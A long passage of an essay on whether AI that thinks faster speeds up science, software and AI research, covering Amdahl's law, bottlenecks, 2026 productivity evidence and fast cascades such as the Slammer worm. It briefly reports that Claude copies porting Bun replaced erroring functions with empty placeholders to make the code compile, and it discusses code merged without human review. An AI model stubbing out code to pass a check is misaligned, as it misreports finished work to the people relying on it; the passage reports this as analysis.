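Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposing view in his 2008 blog essay *Thinkism*, named after his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly accepted that machines would probably become smarter than people. But he imagined the day after such a machine appeared, in February 2045, and predicted that "not much" would happen. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and greater intelligence can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, he argued, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

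Kelly's remark about colliders goes too far. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 by thought alone, but they needed a collider to find out which of the competing ideas was right. That confirmation came only in 2012. Kelly's argument is strongest when he applies it to testing ideas rather than producing them.

Kelly discussed simulation as a possible way round the problem in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He wrote that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and that people have to test it against the real thing at the real thing's pace. A reader of a later republication of *Thinkism* replied that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on these models is itself a kind of thinking. Each is right about a different stage of the work. Finding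 out what a model can safely omit takes real time, but after that people can use it to answer any number of questions quickly. Astronomers, for example, can leave a planet's colour out of an orbit calculation because centuries of observation have shown that it makes no difference.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the objection from laboratories to whole economies. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and people and organisations adopting those products. Each happens at its own pace, and adoption is the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their precedents is electricity, which did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened. The large gains came when owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work around electric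 motors. Part of the delay was the time owners took to work out what a factory built for electricity should look like. Fast AI systems could have helped them do that in far less than 40 years, but the owners would still have had to demolish old factories and pay for new ones.

Growth statistics also suggest that research speed has a limited effect on the economy. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, private research and development accounts for about 10% of productivity growth, while capital deepening (giving each worker more machines, buildings and other equipment) accounts for 50%. Much research needs laboratories and instruments as well as researchers. These shares come from an economy in which all researchers were human, and they could change if ideas became very easy to produce, though somebody would still have to build the equipment.

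### Amdahl's law and weak links

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any process in which somebody speeds up one part and leaves the rest alone. Suppose that the whole process takes one unit of time, and that thinking makes up a share *p* of it. Machines that think *s* times faster cut the thinking to *p*/*s*, while the other 1 − *p* takes as long as before. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

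*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The *p* in the earlier formula is *H*/(*H* + *W*). As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches its upper limit of 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of the work that is thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1 billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

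If thinking takes up 90% of the time in a process, thinking ten times faster makes the whole process 5.3 times faster, and thinking a billion times faster makes it only about ten times faster. Cerebras's tests follow this pattern: finished assignments sped up much less than token generation did. For a whole process to run a million times faster, the part that doesn't speed up has to take less than a millionth of the original time, which is about half a minute for a process that takes a year.

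Economists have a similar idea called weak links. Production depends on many tasks, and a large surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. A restaurant with unlimited recipes still needs cooks. The elasticity of substitution measures how well tasks can replace one another, and weak links correspond to values below one. At a value of one half, the standard equation for output becomes exactly Amdahl's formula, with *p* as the share of total spending that goes to the improved task. Under this formula, if software is 2% of an economy and becomes unlimited and free, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%.

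*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models economic growth as machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates in the model, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. This result depends on how quickly the number of those tasks shrinks. If machines took over every task, human work would no longer hold back growth.

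### How a fast thinker could shorten the waiting

Amdahl's formula treats *p* as fixed, which assumes that a fast thinker keeps doing the same work in the same order. *Think Twice* (2013), an anonymous blog post replying to Kelly, lists four ways it might work differently: running experiments faster, making them more efficient, doing many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. The post suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

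That ratio is easy to achieve for some problems. Suppose that one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and that the test for contamination takes a day. A laboratory that tests the samples one at a time may need almost 1,000 days, but with a little thought it could finish in one. It would number the samples in binary, so that each has a ten-digit code of ones and zeros, and then mix ten pools. The first pool would contain a drop of every sample whose first digit is one, the second a drop of every sample whose second digit is one, and so on. The laboratory would test all ten pools on the same day. A positive result means that the matching digit of the contaminated sample's code is one, and a negative result means that it is zero, so the ten results together identify the sample.

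A cleverer method wouldn't help much. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 512 possibilities, so they wouldn't be enough, and the search can't take less than a day because the test itself takes a day. The method also relies on knowing in advance that exactly one sample is bad and that mixing samples doesn't spoil the test. When the problem is unfamiliar, researchers often can't design the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first, so they have to run the experiments one after another.

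The anonymous blogger also points to ideas that people could have had much earlier. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes came only in the last few centuries. Such examples suggest that the world contains unused knowledge that a fast reader could put together. But they are easy to pick with hindsight, and they don't show how many discoveries had to wait for data.

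The blogger cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up even when natural processes don't. In six years, the war brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. He guesses that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. The true figure may be lower, because work on radar and the jet engine began before the war. Governments also achieved the speedup by spending enormous sums as well as by thinking harder.

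How far these methods raise *p* varies a lot between problems. Proving a theorem is close to the ideal case. Suppose a mathematician takes three years to find a proof and other mathematicians take a year to check it. Thinking is then three quarters of the process, so if the checking stays as it is, a fast prover can speed up the whole by at most a factor of four. But a fast prover can write the proof in a formal language that a program called a proof assistant can verify in minutes or hours, which nearly eliminates the wait. It can also try thousands of approaches in parallel, and it doesn't need simulation because the objects it studies are already in the computer. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means. That may take an afternoon for a famous conjecture, but it could take much longer for a new theory with dozens of definitions.

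Rewriting a large program falls in between. In a hypothetical 100-day job, programmers might spend 80 days reading and writing code, 15 waiting for tests to run and five waiting for users to settle what the program should do. Instant thinking would cut the job to 20 days. Running the tests in parallel on more computers might cut the testing to one day, so the whole job would take six days and be about 17 times faster. The fast programmer could also compare the old and new programs on millions of recorded inputs, so it has fewer questions for users. But some behaviour won't appear in any recording, such as what the accounts department does once a year when the totals don't match. The programmer would have to ask about that or wait until the end of the year to find out.

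Clinical trials speed up least. In a typical trial that compares averages in two groups, a standard rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/*d*² patients, where *d* is the drug's effect measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a drug four times as effective, with *d* = 0.8, needs only 25. If hospitals recruit ten patients a week in total and doctors follow each for a year, the weak drug's trial takes 132 weeks and the strong drug's takes 57. Better thinking about which drug to test can therefore make the trial more than twice as fast, but even a much stronger drug can't bring it below a year unless doctors follow patients for less time.

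Researchers could get trial results sooner by measuring something that changes earlier, such as a chemical in the blood, but it has to reliably predict what happens later. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that the drugs caused more deaths. Small trials also miss rare harms. To be 95% confident that a side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, doctors need to see about 3,000 patients without a single case. Running more trials in parallel lets researchers test more drugs in the same year, but it doesn't shorten the year needed to test each drug.

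Design can be a small part of the time it takes to bring a vaccine into use. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. The company and the regulators moved extraordinarily fast by normal standards, and designing the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days.

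### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to estimate the overall effect in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of a model that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, and he listed five things that would limit it:

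- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and reluctance to change, and a well-behaved AI would have to respect many of these.
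- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

Amodei expected these limits to matter most at first. He thought that AI could get around several of them over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He thought clinical trials were slow partly because many drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes a huge trial, and he expected better drugs to get through trials faster. He estimated that biology and medicine might make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

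Amodei's estimate implies a roughly tenfold acceleration. If his machines think 100 times faster than people, Amdahl's formula gives a tenfold gain when thinking makes up 91% of the work. Thinking probably takes up less of biology than that today, so the estimate depends heavily on machines changing how biologists work. Amodei expected this, and he assumed that researchers would be better and more numerous as well as faster.

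He took the same view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay mostly about dangers. He described a country of 50 million geniuses that could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took, and repeated that the response time of the physical world might limit such systems. He also considered sustained economic growth of 10 to 20% a year possible, which would double an economy in about four to seven years. That would be far faster than any rich country grows now, but far too slow to remake the world in a week.

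### Slow corporations

AI research is more likely than biology to speed up greatly, because most of its experiments run on computers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt (the main author) and Eli Lifland, who both study how quickly AI might advance, try to estimate the speed-up by comparing three imaginary companies. These include AutomatedCorp, whose researchers are AIs working 50 times faster than people, and SlowCorp, which is handicapped to a similar degree.

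| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | the median at a leading AI company | a normal mixture | the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (chip-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

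All three companies can do the same total amount of computing. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If so, he argues, moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by a similar factor of at least 10, with a best guess of about 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to make far less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to make only a little more, has to explain why the two comparisons differ.

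One explanation is Amdahl's law. Suppose that thinking takes up 18% of the time on a typical project at NormalCorp and experiments take up the rest. If the staff thought 50 times more slowly, the project would take about ten times longer, in line with Greenblatt's guess, but if they thought 50 times faster, they would finish it only 1.2 times as fast. Thinking would have to take up 92% of the time for speed alone to make the project ten times faster, and 97% to make it twenty times faster. AutomatedCorp's larger and better staff could make up some of the difference by choosing better experiments.

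Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated this kind of asymmetry, comparing it to a farm that would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that it matters much. The computing available to AI researchers has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012 without making their labour useless, so they don't seem to be working at some special point of balance. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do. To them, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could make the same argument about it. People have no particular reason to believe that they think at exactly the speed beyond which more speed is useless. That is a fair guess if nobody knows how research time divides up, but it is possible to find out, for example by recording how long researchers at an AI company spend waiting for results.

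In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, one critic argued that research is limited by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models rather than by computing in general. The growth in computing since 2012 has gone largely into making experiments bigger, so it is weak evidence of what happens when researchers can't run more of the big ones. The critic doubted that any number of trials on models as small as GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models. Another participant quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that changes that help small models can hurt large ones. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models instead. By his estimate, training with a thousandth of the computing would set it back a little over four years in algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times faster would soon recover. This works only if a smaller model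 can have the abilities the company wants.

Another reader objected to the SlowCorp example, in which a company has 625,000 chips for every researcher and too little time to finish a normal training run. A real company put in that position would struggle because its methods evolved for a different balance of people and chips. A company that had developed under those conditions would have automated far more of its work and trained its models in a day. So part of SlowCorp's imagined failure comes from unfamiliarity, and reversing that part would not help AutomatedCorp. The reader still expected SlowCorp to be slower than today's companies but had no idea by how much.

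Computing time limits even perfect researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* examines two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models could take months. If training keeps taking three months, a company can produce only four successive generations a year, however fast its researchers think. The researchers can make each generation a bigger improvement or find ways to train faster, and Greenblatt's estimate assumes a good deal of both.

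### When a large problem yields to speed

In all these examples, the wait is for information that nobody has yet, a check on whether an answer is right, or the physical work of carrying it out. Fast thinking can solve a large problem when all three waits are short. For that, the information must already be available, and a computer must be able to check answers quickly and carry out the solution.

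The failure of just one of these conditions can be enough to limit how fast the world changes. Forecasters lack the information to predict the weather a month ahead, because no instrument measures the atmosphere finely enough and small errors grow. A paint meant to last 30 years is hard to check, because artificial ageing in a laboratory only roughly imitates three decades of weather. A better national railway timetable may be easy to compute and check, but it will be slow to carry out if it needs new track.

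Problems can also move from one group to another. Progress on protein structure was slow until there were enough measurements, and then it was fast. A robotic laboratory that runs day and night would shorten the wait for some kinds of data, and an agency that accepted electronic evidence could shorten the wait for approval. Such changes make speed more valuable because they reduce *W*, which makes *H*/*s* a larger part of the total. But until almost all the waiting is gone, a machine a million times faster than people gains little over one a hundred times faster.

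Whether a project meets the conditions doesn't depend on whether its purpose is good. An attacker stealing files from a badly defended computer network has advantages that a laboratory looking for a cure lacks. The attacker can find much of the necessary information on the network itself, knows at once whether a break-in has worked, and only has to move data.

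## What faster AI work has produced so far

In measurements from 2026, AI sped up work most on tasks with a fixed goal that a computer can score. The speed-up was much smaller for whole software projects, and smaller still for the overall progress of AI research.

### Tasks with a score

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests that the original passed. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

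These multiples measure how fast the finished code runs, not how fast Claude worked. Calculating Claude's speed-up over a person would require knowing how long a person would take to reach a factor of 52. A factor of 4 is two doublings, and a factor of 52 is 5.7 doublings. If every doubling took the researcher equally long, reaching 52 would take 11 to 23 hours. But later doublings usually take longer because the easy improvements come first, and some researchers might never reach 52. Anthropic also warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs.

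In another case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with very little explanation. Claude found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days, which would make Claude 8 to 12 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. Anthropic chose this example, so it shows what is possible but may not be typical.

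Claude agents have also done well on a scored research problem, which was to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when it was trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 combined hours and $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total, so the extra hours explain a good part of the result. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

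### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code, and until 2026 it was written mostly in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days in May and cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the AI translation was about 33 times faster in calendar time. But the one-year figure is his own guess, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

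Sumner supervised the work closely. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were running in small teams, in which one copy wrote code, two looked for faults and one applied the corrections. Sumner read their output for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of repairing the code himself. At first the copies kept disrupting one another's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to get the program to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

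Most of the speed came from the number of copies. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would spend 6,000 hours on the port. If 64 copies ran day and night for 11 days, they ran for about 16,900 hours, so an hour of one copy's time replaced only about 21 minutes of an engineer's. Together they produced 690 million tokens, or about 11 a second per copy, far slower than such models can generate text. They presumably spent much of the remaining time reading code and waiting for the computer. If fewer than 64 copies were running for part of the time, each did somewhat more per hour than calculated here. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days. Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and getting the tests to pass took most of the other nine.

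Those tests made the project possible. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, and because its developers had written the suite in a third language, it worked on the new version without changes. The port met all the conditions for a fast solution, since the old program contained the necessary information, a computer could check the answer, and nobody had to build anything physical. Even so, 19 known faults got past the tests, and the team fixed them afterwards.

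Sumner merged the new code into the main version of Bun on 14 May, but he didn't yet trust it enough for a general release. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of the tool. On 19 July, 77 days after the port began, the newest regular release of Bun was still the Zig version. If a port by hand had needed the same trial period, it would have taken 431 days to reach the same stage: 365 for the port and 66 for the time since the merge. Including the trial period therefore reduces the speed advantage from 33 times to 5.6 times.

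### Doubling a company's output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before it is added. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

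By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The study attributes only part of this increase to AI. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Its main estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level, although these methods may understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

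The extra code soon ran into a shortage of reviewers:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

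The share of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but wouldn't reveal faults that take months to appear. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because they studied one enthusiastic company with unlimited budgets.

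Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, a 180% increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work and the rest went no faster. The number of releases is also a crude measure, because a release may contain anything from a single correction to a year of new features.

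Evidence on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active accounts may be responsible for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people make with AI close without any explicit review.

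### Seven hundred manuscripts

This problem should be smaller in mathematics, because proof assistants can check formal proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

At a week per manuscript, one specialist would take about 14 years to referee them all. Formal proofs would shorten this a great deal, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims. At an afternoon per manuscript, that would take one person nearly a year and a half. Mathematicians can share the work, though only a handful may be able to do it for a narrow topic. A model can therefore produce proofs much faster than mathematicians can find out which are right and which are interesting.

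### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that had no ready-made score. Both came from unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data have changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

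The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

More speed would not have fixed the two agents' work. They finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

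The study covered only two questions, a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that AI will spread slowly, took part in the study, but so did researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

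Anthropic's agents did far better on the supervision problem, probably because they had a number to improve. On an open question, a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, and the agents were poor at that. Anthropic has some evidence that models are improving at such judgements. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

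### The pace of AI research

AI companies report large gains among their own staff. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is a count of lines of code. In March it asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was 4 times as much, though Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. It has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research.

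Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the comparison with SlowCorp, estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that by April 2026 AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about as much as working 1.6 times faster would have. He argues that people get much larger numbers, perhaps 3 to 20 times, when they imagine doing their current work without AI, because they now choose tasks that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher who draws ten charts in an hour with AI may truthfully say that they would once have taken her ten hours, but without AI she would have drawn only the one she needed.

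Greenblatt estimated that AI had sped up AI progress as a whole by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The gain is small because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and some progress comes simply from training bigger models on more data. His figures fit Amdahl's law if engineering makes up 35 to 44% of the process. Even instantaneous engineering would then make AI progress at most 1.8 times faster, unless AI also sped up the rest. Greenblatt gave his estimates as best guesses, without detailed support, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

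Epoch AI's index, an outside measure that combines AI models' results on many tests, also shows steady progress. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length. It rose at a rate of 14.8 points a year until August 2025, and 14.9 from then until June 2026. If AI tools had made research several times faster during the second period, the score might have risen faster too. But the steady rate is only weak evidence that they didn't, because a model released in June reflects research from months earlier, and each new point on the index may take more work than the last.

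Even a modest speed-up could matter if it led to further ones. Better models help researchers build better models, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 6%, which brings another 3.6%, and so on. The gains would shrink toward zero and total 25%. If each improvement instead brought one at least as large, the process would sustain itself until something else limited it. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, but better research agents or cheaper experiments could change that.

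### Which bottlenecks the results reveal

The largest multiples in this evidence come from companies that sell AI, or from their employees. Anthropic reported the 52-fold, eightfold and fourfold figures about its own models and staff, and the comparison for Bun rests on Sumner's guess. Outside researchers produced the 1.46 figure at the software company and the two rejected papers. They found smaller effects, but they also studied work that is harder to speed up, so who did the measuring doesn't explain the whole gap.

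The bottleneck objection describes these projects well so far, but the delays came mostly from human reviewers, trial periods and limited computing, not from the living cells and particle colliders that Kelly had in mind. The research agents failed because they lacked judgement. Companies can change some of these limits quickly. A model with better judgement about when to abandon an idea might succeed at a research project where these agents failed, without producing tokens any faster. Small overall gains in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the gains will stay small.

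A company can also go faster by asking people to check less, as the one that He and colleagues studied did. Its AI reviewers kept up with the flow of code, but catching every serious mistake is harder. When Anthropic tested its own automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool would still have helped.

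## Chain reactions among fast automated systems

When a company asks people to check less, more of its work passes directly from one machine to another. The third premise of the speed argument is that fast systems that interact with one another produce effects as quickly as the systems themselves operate. Computer worms and share-trading programs have interacted in this way for decades. They make a good test of the premise because they are much simpler than AI agents and investigators have reconstructed some of their failures to the second.

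### Loops, cascades and slack

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input. Negative feedback opposes a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room, while positive feedback strengthens it.

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon were driving up each other's prices for an out-of-print textbook on fruit flies. One program set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner didn't have a copy and would have had to buy one. Together the two rules multiplied both prices by about 1.27 each day, so they doubled roughly every three days, and the higher one reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody stepped in. Starting from $50, that climb would take about eight weeks. Either rule makes sense against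 a competitor who sets prices by hand.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components one at a time, because it arises through their interaction. The textbook prices are a modest example. Anyone who saw both pricing rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic, but each seller knew only one of them.

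A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failing part causes others to fail. Suppose ten power lines each carry 85 units of current, and each has a switch that disconnects it above 100. If one line fails, the other nine share its load and carry 94 each, and the lights stay on. If a second line fails, the remaining eight would have to carry 106 each. Each switch then opens to protect its own line, as designed, and the lights go out.

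The time people have to interrupt a cascade depends on how much slack the system has. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its parts have no slack between them, so that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A factory with a month's supply of parts can keep working after a fire at a supplier, but one that gets parts hourly stops the same day. Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complicated will occasionally have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers fit his description and have remarkably few accidents. Their crews prevent accidents by training constantly and having several people watch each operation, but the watching works only if the operation is slow enough for people to follow.

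### Two calculations

If a process doubles every *d* seconds and people respond after *R* seconds, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of

2^(*R*/*d*)

unless something else stops it. In words, the growth depends on how many doublings fit into the response time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 minute | Growth in 10 minutes | Growth in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 minutes | 2% | 21% | 3 times |
| 1 minute | 2 times | about 1,000 times | about a billion billion times |
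| 8.5 seconds | about 130 times | about 2,000 billion billion times | a number with 128 digits |

Nothing on Earth could grow by the largest of these numbers, so in those cases the process will run out of something long before people respond. Halving the response time halves the number of doublings, which reduces the growth to its square root. Ten doublings become five, and thousandfold growth becomes 32-fold. The faster response helps greatly if the process is still growing when it comes, but not at all if the process has already finished.

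The other calculation is about correcting things too hard. Anyone who has used a shower with a long pipe knows the problem. The water is cold, so the bather turns the tap towards hot, nothing happens, and the bather turns it further. Then the scalding water arrives. Suppose that a controller corrects a deviation *x* at the rate *k*, but that its information is τ seconds old. The deviation then changes according to

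d*x*/d*t* = −*k* *x*(*t* − τ)

If *k*τ is below about 0.37, the deviation dies away smoothly. Between 0.37 and π/2 (about 1.57), the controller overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the one before. Above π/2, the controller's corrections make each swing larger than the one before.

For example, a controller that corrects a deviation at a rate of 10% a second, using information that is five seconds old, has a *k*τ of 0.5 and settles after a small overshoot. If an engineer makes the controller ten times faster but keeps the old sensor, *k*τ rises to 5 and the swings grow without limit. To be stable, the faster controller would need information less than 1.6 seconds old. Speeding up a system's decisions without also getting it newer information can therefore make it less stable.

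Both calculations are illustrations, not models of AI. Real processes rarely keep the same doubling time for long, and a controller that predicts the effects of its actions can compensate for a delay, much as people learn to wait for shower water to change temperature.

### A worm that outran its own network

At 05:30 London time on 25 January 2003, a program only 376 bytes long began spreading between computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed how it spread in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, using traffic recorded at monitored blocks of internet addresses, including an unused network.

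Slammer spread by sending copies of itself to random addresses. An earlier worm, Code Red, did the same, but it spent most of its time waiting because it had to open a connection to each address and get a reply. Slammer fitted into a single packet (the unit in which the internet carries data) and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, infected machines sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second each.

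With 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one Slammer probe in 57,000 found a victim. An infected machine sending 4,000 probes a second therefore infected another about every 14 seconds, which implies a doubling time of about ten seconds. Moore and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds in the first minute. They believed that there were more than 75,000 vulnerable machines, which would account for some of the difference. Code Red's doubling time was 37 minutes. Slammer was about 260 times faster, mainly because its author had removed a wait. Faster computers contributed very little.

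If Slammer had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds from a single machine, it would have reached all 75,000 machines in about two minutes and 20 seconds. Instead, it took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. It slowed down because more and more of its probes went to machines it had already infected, as happens to every worm that picks addresses at random, and because its traffic overloaded the networks that carried it. Scanning across the internet peaked at about 55 million probes a second after roughly three minutes, whereas 75,000 machines scanning at the early average rate would have sent 300 million.

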